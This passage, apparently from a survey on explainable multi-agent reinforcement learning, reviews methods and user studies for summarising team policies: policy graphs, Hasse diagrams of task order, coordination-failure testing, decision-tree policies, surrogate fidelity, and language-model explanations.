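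Both prepared groups sent the agent after weapons more often than the unprepared group did, and the difference was greatest in the first two of four rounds. The unprepared group moved towards the same arrangement later. Average scores were almost identical, at 1,287 for the readers, 1,295 for those who had practised and 1,275 for the unprepared group. Eight of the 20 readers said they had needed a round or two before they could use the document, and most participants found the formulas behind the agent's priorities too complicated to help during play.

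One drawback of the document was that its readers tended to leave all the weapons to the agent and stay safe themselves. This reliably earned about 1,300 points, but the highest scores required finishing early, and the agent couldn't identify every weapon in time on its own. People who had practised with the agent were more willing to experiment, although they reported more effort and frustration. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining the document with structured practice and free exploration.

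A briefing that makes one arrangement look obviously right may stop people from looking for a better one. The maze study's procedure partly guards against this by presenting the strategies as alternatives and having people try each one. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists landmarks, important sequences and critical states as ways to summarise a policy. These summaries leave out different things, and the difference matters considerably to a partner. People can learn from five impressive clips that the agent is competent, but they also learn where to stand if they see the landmarks of all four maze strategies.

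## Summarising how several agents divide and order their work

Accurate descriptions of each agent in a team can still give a false picture of the team. Suppose two cooks play 100 recorded games. In 40 of them, cook 1 fetches dishes and cook 2 brings onions. In the other 60, cook 1 brings onions, while cook 2 fetches dishes in 30 and carries soup to the window in 30. Bringing onions is therefore the most common job for both cook 1 (60 games) and cook 2 (40 games). Someone who read only a summary of each cook's most common job would expect both to bring onions in the same game, which never happened.

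Adding the full probabilities to each agent's description doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each cook in the ring-shaped corridor walks clockwise in half of its games. The two cooks might always walk the same way, or they might always walk in opposite directions and block each other, and their separate descriptions would be the same in both cases. Only recordings of the whole team show which habits occur together.

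### One cook's view of the kitchen

Several methods for teams grew out of the policy graph, which was first used for single agents. Its nodes are simplified situations, and its arrows are the actions that lead from one situation to another, each with a probability. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) developed algorithms that describe a robot's policy and answer people's questions about it. *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) introduced a graph of simplified situations that shows each decision in the context of what the agent will probably do next.

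Domènech i Vila, Gnatyshak and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment*, built policy graphs for trained agents in five Overcooked-AI kitchens. They reduced each situation to ten facts, including what each cook is holding, the state of the pot and which direction the partner is in. These facts can combine in over 37 million ways, but 1,500 recorded games per kitchen produced graphs of only 900 to 8,566 nodes. In one node, the agent stands beside the onions holding a dish while a soup is ready. It moves away 80% of the time, and otherwise tries to pick up an onion, which does nothing because its hands are full.

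To test the graphs, the researchers used each one as a surrogate model, a readable model that imitates an unreadable policy. The surrogate played 500 games, looking up its actions in the graph. Surrogates that chose actions with the recorded probabilities consistently behaved like the original agents. Surrogates that always took the most common action beat the originals in two kitchens but failed in another. In one kitchen, counters separate the cooks so that neither can make soup alone, and the surrogate needed its partner's position to score well. It didn't need this information in most of the other kitchens.

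The graphs' answers were hard to use. One answer to when the agent interacts with an object was a list of 159 situations, and the researchers admit that the reasons behind some other answers were unclear. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) later added intentions to such graphs, to answer questions about how and why an agent acts as well as what it does. But each graph still describes only one agent. It represents the partner only as a direction and an object in hand, so a reader can't see how the two cooks have divided the work.

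### A chart for a centrally controlled team

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, represented the whole team's behaviour in one graph. In their setting, a single policy takes in every agent's situation and chooses all their actions together, so each recorded step covers the whole team. They reduced each situation to yes-or-no facts, such as whether a robot has found the victim, and estimated the probability of each transition by counting recorded steps. For a search-and-rescue problem with three robots, the graph had 63 team situations and 577 transitions.

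To make this readable, the summary shows only the most probable route from the start to the completed mission. A route's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If each step with probability $p$ has length $-\ln p$, the most probable route is also the shortest, and a standard shortest-path algorithm can find it. The summary is a chart with a row for each robot and a column for each stage at which at least one robot completes a task. If two robots have the same task in the same column, they did it together. In the three-robot example, the drone and a ground robot rescue the victim, then the two ground robots clear an obstacle, and then the drone fights a fire.

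Each step in the chart is one the team took together in some recording, so the chart avoids the mistake with the two onion carriers. But even the most probable route may be rare. With five robots, the route passed through 24 situations. If each of its 23 steps had a probability of 0.9, the team would follow the whole route only about 9% of the time.

In a study with 116 people, participants correctly answered an average of 1.8 of 2 questions with the chart and 0.9 with an animation of the same route. The reported statistics overstate the certainty of this result because they treat several answers from the same person as independent, but the difference is large.

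In the 2022 study, Boggess and colleagues also adapted Hayes and Shah's method to answer questions about a team. A direct adaptation failed to finish within an hour for the larger teams, because every added robot multiplies the conditions to compare. The researchers therefore restricted the comparison to the robots, facts and actions relevant to the question, which cut the time to seconds. Participants answered 5.2 of 6 questions correctly with the restricted version, compared with 2.3 with the direct adaptation.

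However, the designers specified what was relevant, including the rule that a rescue needs both a drone and a ground robot. Any statement in the resulting explanation that the two must cooperate therefore partly repeats what the designers already knew.

The follow-up paper *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2023) addresses questions about order, such as why robots I and II don't clear the obstacle before robot II fights the fire alone. Its method searches the graph for a route that fits the requested order. If it finds none, it runs the team again from the situations closest to the request, in case the recordings missed something. If there is still no route, it explains the first task that fails, corrects the request at that point and repeats the process until it has explained every failure.

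With these explanations, 88 people answered 3.1 of 4 questions correctly on average, compared with 0.6 with explanations from a method adapted from single agents. The difference is less surprising because that method explained only the first failure, and two of the four requests in each trial had more than one failure, so its readers sometimes lacked a fact they needed.

### Robots without a shared clock

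Many teams have no central controller. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, consider robots that each follow their own policy, see only nearby squares and act without a shared clock. Each robot's recording gives its own tasks in order, but the recordings can't be lined up moment by moment. Only joint tasks link them. The method assumes that robots finish a joint task at the same moment, so everything earlier in either robot's recording must have happened before that task was finished.

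This gives a partial order, in which some pairs of tasks have a known order and others do not. Boggess and colleagues draw it as a Hasse diagram, a standard way to show a partial order with as few lines as possible. Each node is a task, labelled with the agents that completed it, and a route along the arrows from one task to another means that the first came earlier. The algorithm works on one run at a time:

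1. Create an empty start node.
2. Go through one agent's tasks in order. Create a node for any task that doesn't have one yet, and otherwise add the agent to the existing node.
3. Draw an arrow to each task from the agent's previous task, or from the start node if it is the agent's first.
4. Once all the agents are in, delete any arrow whose two ends are also connected by a longer route.

Suppose agent 1 does task A and then C, agent 2 does B and then C, and agent 3 does only D. Agents 1 and 2 complete C together.

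| Agent added | Nodes created or changed | New arrows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (agent 1), C (agent 1) | start → A, A → C |
| 2 | B (agent 2), C (agents 1 and 2) | start → B, B → C |
| 3 | D (agent 3) | start → D |

This diagram has no arrows to delete. If a fourth agent had helped with C and done nothing else, the algorithm would have drawn an arrow from the start to C and then deleted it, because the route through A already shows that C comes after the start.

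A and B both came before C, in an unknown order, and D could have happened at any point. Of the 24 possible orders of the four tasks, 8 fit the diagram.

Boggess and colleagues define what makes such a summary correct and complete. Let $\rho$ be a path through the diagram, and let $\rho^i$ be the same path with only the tasks that agent $i$ worked on. Let $\text{trace}(\omega^i)$ be the order of tasks in that agent's recording. The diagram is correct if, for every path and every agent,

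$$\rho^i = \emptyset \quad \text{or} \quad \rho^i \sqsubseteq \text{trace}(\omega^i),$$

where $\sqsubseteq$ means that the tasks on the path keep the order they have in the recording. The diagram is complete if every agent has at least one path with $\rho^i = \text{trace}(\omega^i)$.

In the example, the path through A and C matches agent 1's full recording. Only C on that path applies to agent 2, which is also consistent with agent 2's recording, and nothing on it applies to agent 3. The path through B and C matches agent 2's recording, and the path to D matches agent 3's, so the diagram is correct and complete.

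Boggess and colleagues prove that the algorithm always produces a correct and complete diagram. Every arrow agrees with the order in which events happened, so no path can reverse an agent's tasks. Deleting an arrow between two tasks does not lose their order, because a longer path still connects them.

The proof covers only one recorded run, so a diagram can be complete in this sense and still omit most of what the team does in other runs. Landmark states instead describe what a strategy's runs have in common.

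The algorithm also needs every task to be distinct. If a cook fetches an onion, puts it in the pot and then fetches another, "fetch an onion" comes both before and after "fill the pot", and the arrows form a loop. Anyone using the method in Overcooked-AI would have to give each fetch its own label, such as "fetch onion 1" and "fetch onion 2".

Since the algorithm uses only each partner's sequence of tasks, one of the partners could be a person. Boggess and colleagues did not try this, but it would be a simple way to describe how a team of people and agents had divided its work.

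### When, why not and what next

The program can also use the diagrams to answer questions such as "When do agents 1 and 2 complete C?" It first checks which tasks have a known order relative to C. A and B lead to C, but D has no route to or from it, so D's order is uncertain. The program then describes each node by a list of yes-or-no facts and looks for the shortest rule that separates the nodes where agents 1 and 2 complete C from the others.

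The Quine–McCluskey algorithm finds the rule by merging conditions that differ in a single fact. Suppose someone had watched the team with a clock and seen it complete C both with D done and with D not done. Writing $\land$ for "and", $\lor$ for "or" and $\lnot$ for "not", the full condition would be

$$(A \land B \land D) \lor (A \land B \land \lnot D) = A \land B,$$

and D drops out because it makes no difference. Without a clock, nobody knows whether D was already done. The program therefore counts uncertain facts as true, keeps them in the comparison and marks them with "may" in the final sentence. For the example, the answer would be that A and B must be completed before agents 1 and 2 complete C, and that D may need to be completed.

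To answer "Why don't agents 1 and 2 complete C when only A is done?", the program compares that situation with the nodes where they did complete C. B is missing, so the answer is that B must be completed and D may need to be completed too.

To answer "What do the agents do after A?", the program lists the tasks that A's arrows point to as certain, and the tasks with no known order relative to A as possible. The answer is that C follows A, and B and D may follow it.

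The word "must" is too strong in these answers. The program uses only recordings of what the team did, so it can't distinguish a requirement of the task from a habit of the agents. If a fallen tree blocks the way to C until someone completes A, then A must come first. But the recordings and the answer would be the same if agent 1 had simply learned to do A first. The difference matters to a person who wants to change the team's behaviour, because retraining can change a habit but not a requirement of the task.

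"May need to be" is misleading in the other direction, because it suggests that D could be a condition for C, when the diagram shows only that the order is unknown. In the example, agent 3 might be working in another part of the building, where D has nothing to do with C.

"What next" answers that draw on many runs have a further problem. The published procedure collects the direct successors from every diagram into one list, so a task that followed task A in only one run out of 100 counts as certain. In a foraging problem with nine tasks, one answer listed all eight other tasks as certain, probably because the program combined the successors from different runs.

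### Eight nodes or eight hundred

Boggess and colleagues tested their method on trained agents in four simulated settings: search and rescue, where robots fight fires and help victims; foraging, where agents collect food; a warehouse, where they deliver items; and a pressure-plate problem, where some agents hold doors open for others. They compared it with a method adapted from work on single agents, which drew a separate graph of each agent's task sequences over 100 runs. To answer questions, the adapted method combined the agents' separate explanations into one list.

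| Setting | Agents | Tasks | Nodes in one Hasse diagram | Nodes in the separate graphs | "When" answer: certain and uncertain conditions | "When" answer from the comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9 | 7 | 8 | 534 | 9 and 2 | 54 |
| Foraging | 9 | 9 | 10 | 723 | 13 and 11 | 104 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 19 | 20 | 1,274 | 0 and 153 | 267 |
| Pressure plates | 7 | 6 | 7 | 265 | 8 and 3 | 20 |

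The counts of 8 and 534 nodes in search and rescue are not directly comparable, because the 8 nodes cover a single run and the 534 cover 100 runs. A Hasse diagram has one node for each task and one for the start, so seven tasks always give eight nodes, however the team behaves. All 100 runs produced different diagrams, so showing every one would take 800 nodes, more than the method the diagrams are supposed to simplify.

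Boggess and colleagues suggest showing a representative diagram, such as the most frequent one. That works if the team has a few regular plans, but not when all 100 diagrams are different, because none is more frequent than the others. They point out that the number of arrows per diagram took only six different values across these 100, which suggests some regularity. But two diagrams can have the same number of arrows even if no task is done by the same robot in both, and a person working alongside the robots would certainly notice that difference.

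It might help to group the diagrams by which agent did what, as Pandya and colleagues grouped recorded games into strategies before describing them. A diagram for each group would show the team's choices, and the number of runs in the group would show how often the team makes them.

The "when" answers in the table are a fairer comparison, because both methods draw on the same 100 runs. They are considerably shorter in search and rescue and in foraging. The clearest failure is the largest warehouse problem, with 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones. Boggess and colleagues attribute this to the robots acting largely asynchronously. The diagrams for that problem averaged 19 arrows for 20 nodes, about what four robots would produce if each worked through its own list without meeting the others. Telling an operator that these robots don't wait for each other would be more useful than listing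 153 things that may need to happen first.

The way the agents were trained also limited the tests. The main results come from agents that shared their experience during training, though each acted alone afterwards. When the researchers trained each agent independently, learning did not converge in the largest foraging and warehouse problems, so they used smaller ones. Even in a warehouse problem with three robots and four tasks, the answer contained two uncertain conditions and no certain one.

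### What participants could answer

Twenty people took part in the study of the summaries. On average, they answered 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the new method and 3.1 with the separate graphs. The questions were about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task always came before another. Participants rated the new summaries higher for completeness, but the differences in the other six ratings, including understanding and trust, were not significant.

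For each of the three most frequent plans, participants saw a table of who did each task and a list of rules about the order, not a Hasse diagram. The comparison method showed graphs side by side with each agent's most likely sequence highlighted, which encourages the mistake of adding up separate summaries. The new version differed in both content and layout, so the study can't separate the benefit of the partial order from the benefit of using a table.

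A second study, with 21 people, tested the explanations given in answer to questions. With the new explanations, participants answered significantly more questions correctly for all three types of query. They didn't take longer, and they rated the explanations higher on all seven measures.

The comparison method was again at a disadvantage, because its explanations listed only conditions that were certain. One sample question asked participants to select every task that could come next, and another offered "maybe" as an answer. Both would be hard for someone who had read only about certainties. The study shows that people can use information about uncertainty when they have it, even though the longer answers might have confused them. It doesn't show that the new method would beat another one that also described the whole team.

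Boggess and colleagues knew of no earlier method for summarising teams of this kind, so they had few good alternatives. Still, a stronger test would compare the table with a plain list of the most common recorded team runs, or compare the full answers with the same answers without the "may" clauses. Either comparison would show more clearly which part of the method helps.

Their example of a user is a rescue operator in the field, who reads a summary and decides which tasks to prioritise. Participants in the three Boggess studies only read explanations of simulated robots and answered questions. They did not direct the robots or work beside them. The studies therefore measured gains in understanding, and nobody knows whether the summaries would help the operator's team rescue more people. There is reason for caution, because in the surveillance flights that Bowers and colleagues studied,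 people who had read about their partner divided the work differently but scored about the same.

### Agents that expect different things

Hasse diagrams contain only completed tasks, so they are a poor record of coordination failures. If two robots spend the whole run waiting for each other, their joint task doesn't appear. Someone looking for such failures has to find the runs in which they happen, and simulating a large team from every possible starting position takes a lot of computation.

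Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, choose starting positions by comparing the agents' own estimates of success. Agents trained on a shared reward should expect roughly the same total reward from the same situation. For two agents with observations $o_1$ and $o_2$, the method selects a starting position for testing if

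$$\left|\max_a Q_1(o_1,a) - \max_a Q_2(o_2,a)\right| > \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a threshold set in advance. If one agent expects 100 points and the other expects 20, at least one of them is wrong about what the team is going to do. The check takes a single calculation per agent and doesn't require running the game. In most of the configurations tested, across four simulated environments, the selected positions exposed more failures than random testing or a genetic search did.

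The researchers counted a run as a failure if its reward was unusually low, so some failures may come from one agent playing badly rather than from poor coordination. The method also checks only the starting position, and it needs access to each agent's Q-values, which some types of trained agent don't have.

Two agents can also predict the same score while planning incompatible actions. If they learned opposite directions round the ring corridor in separate training runs, each predicts a full score, so the difference between their estimates is zero even though they will collide. Comparing the directions they would take at the junction, as Pandya and colleagues compared actions under different strategies, would show the conflict before the game started.

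## Expressing a policy as decision trees and plain language

A decision tree can represent an agent's whole policy, whereas summaries and diagrams show only some of what the agent has done. The tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a soup is ready, and each sequence of answers ends in a leaf that gives an action. Anyone can follow the branches to work out what the agent will do in a given situation.

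Developers can train a decision tree to control the agent directly. Such a tree is a white-box policy, meaning one whose rules a person can read. Alternatively, they can train a neural network as usual and then fit a tree to it as a surrogate model. A person who reads a white-box tree correctly will understand how the agent behaves, but the agent may play worse because trees are harder to train. Fitting a surrogate doesn't change the agent's play, but the surrogate can be an inaccurate description of it.

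### Training the tree itself

Paleja and colleagues trained white-box trees, which they call interpretable discrete control trees, for two kitchens, Optional Collaboration and Forced Coordination. In Forced Coordination, a barrier separates the cooks and they have to pass items across it.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy's numbers in many small steps, but a tiny change usually leaves the answer to a yes-or-no test as it was, so the learning process can't tell which direction would raise the reward. The method therefore starts from soft tests. If the list $\vec{x}$ describes the situation, node $i$ of the tree computes

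$$y_i = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-\alpha(\vec{w}_i^{\,T}\vec{x} - b_i)\big)},$$

where $\vec{w}_i$ holds a weight for each feature of the situation, $b_i$ is a threshold, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the result moves from 0 to 1. This is the sigmoid function, and $y_i$ is the share of the decision that goes down the "yes" branch.

Suppose a node has a weight of 2 for "a soup is ready" and 0.5 for "the partner is holding a dish", with a threshold of 1 and $\alpha = 1$. If a soup is ready and the partner's hands are empty, the weighted sum is 2 and $y_i = 1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. The tree then follows both branches, with 73% of the weight on "yes" and 27% on "no". A tree with hundreds of such nodes would be too complicated for a person to read.

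The method hardens each node in two steps. It first keeps only one feature, here the soup, so the node tests whether a soup is ready by comparing 2 times that feature with 1. It then rounds the result to yes or no, so the agent follows a single branch. During training, the program uses the hard answer to choose the action but calculates the weight changes as if the answer had been soft. This method, called the straight-through trick, lets the tree learn while acting in its readable form.

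Each leaf holds a probability for every macro-action, a multi-step action treated as one choice, such as "get an onion". To make the agent more predictable, Paleja and colleagues added an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of a leaf's numbers and was meant to concentrate each leaf on a few actions. Probabilities always add up to 1, so the penalty can only have an effect if it applies to the raw scores used to compute them. The researchers also tried leaves with one fixed action each, which would have been easier to read, but those trees did not learn to play as well.

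The tests use 13 yes-or-no features, which cover what each cook is holding, the state of the pots and what is on the counters. Macro-actions keep the tree small because a separate route planner works out the individual steps. But this also hides some habits. In the ring-shaped corridor, the planner would choose between clockwise and counterclockwise, and the tree would not show that choice.

### Pruning without changing the behaviour

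Small trees are easy to read but hard to train. Paleja and colleagues trained trees with 8 to 256 leaves in Forced Coordination, and the larger ones scored higher. The researchers therefore trained trees with 256 leaves and then simplified them by contextual pruning, which removes only the parts that no situation can reach.

The pruning program works down from the top of the tree and tracks the values each feature can still have. At the start, every feature can be 0 or 1. Below the "yes" branch of "is a soup ready?", that feature can only be 1. If a node further down that branch tests for the soup again, its "no" branch is unreachable, so the program deletes it. The program also removes any test whose threshold lies outside the possible range, such as one that compares a yes-or-no feature with 1.4. The pruned tree makes exactly the same choices as the original.

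A tree with 256 leaves has 255 tests. After pruning, the tree for Forced Coordination had two leaves and the one for Optional Collaboration had three. Since pruning doesn't change behaviour, nearly all of the tests in the trained trees must have been redundant or unreachable. The extra size helped the learning process find a policy, but very little of it was needed to express that policy.

### What two or three leaves can express

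The trees scored well below neural networks in simulation, over 50 games each:

| Kitchen | Tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Optional Collaboration | 171 | 295 |
| Forced Coordination | 315 | 403 |

These gaps reflect differences in training as well as any performance lost to readability. Each tree learned alongside a single partner, while the networks learned with a population of 96 partners through fictitious co-play. Each score also comes from games with that agent's own training partners. A cleaner comparison would train a tree and a network with the same partners in the same way.

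A tree with two leaves has one test, so the agent's whole policy is one fact about the kitchen and a set of action probabilities for each result. That is nearly enough for some jobs, such as supplying onions and dishes to a partner across the barrier in Forced Coordination. A workable tree could test only whether the cook's hands are full. If they are, the cook puts the item on the counter, and if not, it fetches an onion with a probability of 0.75 or a dish with a probability of 0.25. A soup needs three onions and one dish, so the proportions are right in the long run. But any four items in a row would include exactly three onions and one dish only $4 \times 0.75^3 \times 0.25 \approx 42\%$ of the time, and the partner could never rely on the next item being the one they needed.

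Sharing ingredients reliably in Optional Collaboration takes more than this, because a cook has to respond to what it is holding, what the pot already contains and what its partner has left on the counter. A tree needs at least four leaves to make those three tests, and the trained tree had three. Its score of 171 is also far below the 306 points that the hand-written cooks earned by working separately. A larger tree could express the sharing strategy, but training did not find one. These trees were therefore easy to read partly because their strategies were simple, and it is still unknown whether a trained tree that cooperated well would be short enough to read. Paleja and colleagues did let people extend the trees by hand.

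### A tree written by a language model

*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the policy tree, which avoids the difficulty of training one. The system, Co-π-tree, has one tree that predicts what the partner is doing now and another that uses this prediction to choose among six macro-actions, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup. For example, if a soup is ready and the partner seems about to deliver it, the agent can start on the next pot.

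The system builds and improves the trees in a loop, using GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, for all the writing:

1. The model writes both trees as text, given the rules of the game and some example situations.
2. It translates them into ordinary program code.
3. The code plays with a simulated partner, and the system records the score, the actions that could not be carried out and the wrong predictions.
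4. The model reads this record, picks the one branch that seems to be doing the most damage and proposes a change to it.
5. The model writes new trees with that change, and the loop starts again. It runs ten times.

The system keeps a new pair of trees $T_k$ only if its score $S_k$ is at least as high as the best accepted score so far:

$$T_k^\star = \begin{cases} T_k & \text{if } S_k \ge S_{k-1}^\star,\\ T_{k-1}^\star & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

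The recorded best score can therefore never fall, even if the trees get worse. Scores in this game vary by tens of points between games, so a worse pair of trees may be accepted because of a lucky score, and later revisions then have to match that score to be accepted.

Once the loop ends, the agent plays from the finished code without calling the language model. As a result, it took 97% less time per decision than two agents that call a language model while playing.

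In tests, Co-π-tree played in five kitchens with AI partners it had not played with while it was being revised. The table gives the average score over a 400-step game for each of the agent's two starting positions.

| Kitchen | Co-π-tree | Best other agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 182 and 180 | 176 and 170 |
| Coordination Ring | 166 and 162 | 156 and 152 |
| Counter Circuit | 118 and 116 | 109 and 106 |
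| Asymmetric Advantages | 275 and 239 | 257 and 229 |
| Forced Coordination | 63 and 36 | 64 and 61 |

Co-π-tree came first in eight of the ten settings, beating the best competitor in those settings by only about 4% to 9%. Its designers report a 35.4% improvement over the average of the other agents, but many of those agents were weak. These scores can't be compared directly with those of Paleja and colleagues, who used shorter games and awarded 60 points instead of 20 for a soup in Forced Coordination.

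The poor result in Forced Coordination comes from overfitting to a partner, which can happen to readable policies as well as neural networks. The loop revises the trees with one partner, so they can come to fit that partner's habits, such as when it leaves a dish on the counter. With a partner that does this at a different time, the same branches choose actions that are legal but earn less reward.

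Twenty volunteers also played with the agent, nearly all of them new to the game. The full system had the highest average score in all five kitchens. It beat a version whose action tree ignored the prediction about the partner, and that version beat one with no prediction. With AI partners, though, the version that ignored the prediction scored higher than the full system in six of the ten settings. The designers suggest that relying on a prediction helps less when the partner's actions are hard to interpret.

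The volunteers practised and played, and the researchers recorded their scores. The study does not report that any volunteer read a tree, edited one or answered a question about one. The human data therefore measure only team performance, and the claim that the trees are readable is based on the researchers' own inspection.

### Reading one of the trees

The study includes a full example policy from Cramped Room, before and after revision. In the original policy, a cook with empty hands always fetched a dish when a soup was ready, even if another pot still needed onions. In the revised policy, the cook fetches a dish only if no pot needs onions. With this and two other changes, the average score rose from 160.0 to 186.7.

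The revised tree also contains a mistake that anyone who knows the rules can find. If the cook is holding a dish and all the pots are idle, the tree's action is to pick up an onion, but a cook can hold only one item. The instructions to the language model give this error as an example of what to avoid. The revision still passed because the system evaluates it only by its score. The agent's actual behavior in that situation depends on code outside the tree that handles impossible actions.

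Other parts of the tree are misleading in a less obvious way. Nine more rules follow the main rule for a cook with empty hands. They cover the same case, and six of them depend on what the partner is doing. If the program stops at the first rule that fits, as a chain of if-else statements normally does, those nine never apply. Someone who read them would think the agent adapts to its partner much more than it does.

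Faults like these could go unnoticed indefinitely in a neural network, whereas people can find them by reading a tree. But doing so took care and some knowledge of programming, and a new user in the middle of a shift would probably miss them.

### Fitting a tree to an unreadable agent

Often people want to keep an existing agent rather than replace it with a weaker one, so they train a surrogate tree to imitate it. They can record the agent's situations and actions and fit a tree to them, but the training data then covers only the situations that the agent itself reaches. If the tree makes a mistake, it may end up in a situation the agent never encountered and make further mistakes there.

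An algorithm called DAgger deals with this by letting the tree act, then running the agent on each situation the tree reached to record the action it would have taken. It adds these situations and actions to the data, fits the tree again, and repeats the process several times. Recordings alone are not enough, because the agent has to be run on the new situations.

The usual measure of success is fidelity, which is how often the surrogate $\hat\pi$ chooses the same action as the real policy $\pi$ over a set $D$ of test situations:

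$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat\pi(x) = \pi(x)\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ stands for 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they don't.

High fidelity tends to require a large tree. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, fitted trees to teams of five to seven simulated drones that had learned to find targets and exchange messages. A tree that used the drones' raw observations matched their decisions 78.2% of the time. With 50 features designed by hand, such as the distance to the nearest target, fidelity rose to 97.9%, but each drone's tree then had about 1,800 tests. Each decision passed through at most 15 of them, so a person could follow a single decision but could not take in the whole tree.

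The drone trees were meant for software, which used them to estimate quantities such as the chance of a collision. When Farooq and Iqbal ran the original neural networks, the results were within 0.6 percentage points of the trees' safety estimates. A tree meant for people has to be smaller, which means losing part of the policy. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) describes a way to prune a tree in steps, measuring the reward after each cut. Unlike contextual pruning, this method removes branches that the agent uses, so the shorter tree may behave differently.

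Even a short tree may not mean much to its reader. The human study in *ReShap* (2026) gave participants values for numbered game features, such as "Feature 4 = 2007.798", to look up in a tree. A person can follow those branches correctly without learning anything about how the agent plays.

### What 95% agreement amounts to

A fidelity of 95% sounds high. But a person who uses the tree to plan ahead needs it to be right several times in a row. If each decision has an independent 95% chance of matching, the chance of agreement throughout 20 decisions is

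$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36,$$

so nearly two times out of three, the agent will depart from the tree at least once. Twenty single steps are only as long as one soup takes to cook. With the drones' 97.9%, the figure is about 65% for one drone. For five drones over the same 20 steps, which makes 100 decisions, it is about 12%.

Real mismatches are not independent, so the true figure depends on where they fall. If every stretch of 20 decisions contains exactly one mismatch, the tree never matches the policy for a whole stretch. If the mismatches are concentrated in a few stretches, the tree matches the policy throughout up to 95% of all stretches. A partner can't tell from the average alone which case applies.

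Average fidelity also weights every mismatch equally. Suppose a cook makes 100 decisions in the ring-shaped corridor and reaches the junction five times. A surrogate that chose the wrong direction at the junction every time but matched the cook everywhere else would have 95% fidelity, yet a person who trusted it would collide with the cook on every round. For a joint task, it would make sense to report fidelity separately for situations where strategies diverge. Pandya and colleagues' method can find these situations.

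Knowing how well a trivial guess would do also helps in interpreting a surrogate's fidelity. *ReShap* leaves one type of surrogate out of its results for two games because the agent had taken the same action throughout the recordings. A rule that always predicted that action would have had perfect fidelity.

How well a surrogate plays is separate from how closely it matches the agent. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports a surrogate for a Ms. Pac-Man agent that scored poorly despite a fidelity of 82.9%. A tree for the game Road Runner matched its agent only 54.7% of the time but outscored it. That might be a reason to use the tree instead of the agent, but someone working with the agent would learn little from a tree that disagrees with it almost half the time.

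### From a branch to a sentence

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, use surrogate trees to produce plain-language explanations. They fit a tree with DAgger and extract the path for the decision being explained, which is the list of tests and answers from the top of the tree to the leaf. They then give a language model a description of the task, an account of what the path represents, three examples of good explanations, and the path itself with the action the agent took.

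The main test is a search-and-rescue game for two agents in a building with 20 rooms. An engineer clears rubble, which may hide victims, and a medic rescues the victims. One example path lists 32 facts, most of them about where there is no rubble and where the agents are not. According to the explanation beside it, the engineer is moving east because a room in that direction contains rubble, and it seems to be looking for rubble to remove. This explanation is much easier to use than the list, but somebody or something had to decide which of the 32 facts mattered.

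The path gives the language model information that the situation alone doesn't. The researchers had agents follow one of three strategies: explore everything first, clear rubble and rescue victims as they turn up, or walk a fixed route and ignore both. In some situations, the first two strategies lead to the same move. An expert checked 20 of GPT-4's explanations for each kind of situation. When the agent was exploring first, explanations based on the path identified that strategy 90% of the time in those ambiguous situations. Explanations based on samples of the agent's past behaviour, or on the current situation alone, never did. They reflected an assumption that an agent in a rescue game would deal with rubble straight away.

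A newer language model would probably write better explanations, but it would still have to guess when a move fits two strategies and nothing in the input distinguishes them.

The paths also reduced invented content, meaning facts or reasoning with no basis in the game. *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), the first version of the work, found such content in 0% to 15% of the path-based explanations, depending on the strategy and situation. In its preference study, about half of the explanations based on samples of behaviour contained some.

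Paths were less useful for conveying details and predicting what came next. When an exploring agent was heading for a distant room, only 25% of the explanations named the right one. When an agent that cleared rubble as it went was about to complete its current goal, GPT-4 could predict its next move from the explanation only 40% of the time, because the path covers only the current decision. A partner often needs this prediction, since the two have to divide the next job when one ends.

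### What readers could predict

In the 2025 study, 29 people watched an agent in the rescue game, predicted its next move, read an explanation and predicted again. Their predictions were significantly more accurate with path-based explanations than with explanations based on samples of behaviour, a template-written version of the path, or no explanation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between path-based explanations and those written by a human expert, though a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

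Participants' opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to how much the explanations helped them. They liked the explanations based on samples of behaviour about as much as the path-based ones, although they predicted the agent's behaviour less accurately with them. In interviews, some said they had noticed that a sample-based explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but had still rated it as highly as the path-based one, or higher, because it could have been true of another agent. Participants also could not tell which explanations contained invented content, since the ones they marked as wrong were not significantly more likely to contain it.

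In the 2023 version, ten people also had five minutes to question the language model. They found this helpful when the agent explored first, which they had not expected, and unnecessary when it cleared rubble straight away. This suggests that explanations are most useful when the agent's strategy differs from what a newcomer would expect.

These results come from hand-written agents, which Zhang, Guo and colleagues chose so that they could check the explanations against each agent's known strategy. A trained agent may not follow such a clear strategy. The participants only watched the agents, so the study shows that their understanding improved but doesn't show whether team performance would improve.

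### Why good prose is a poor sign

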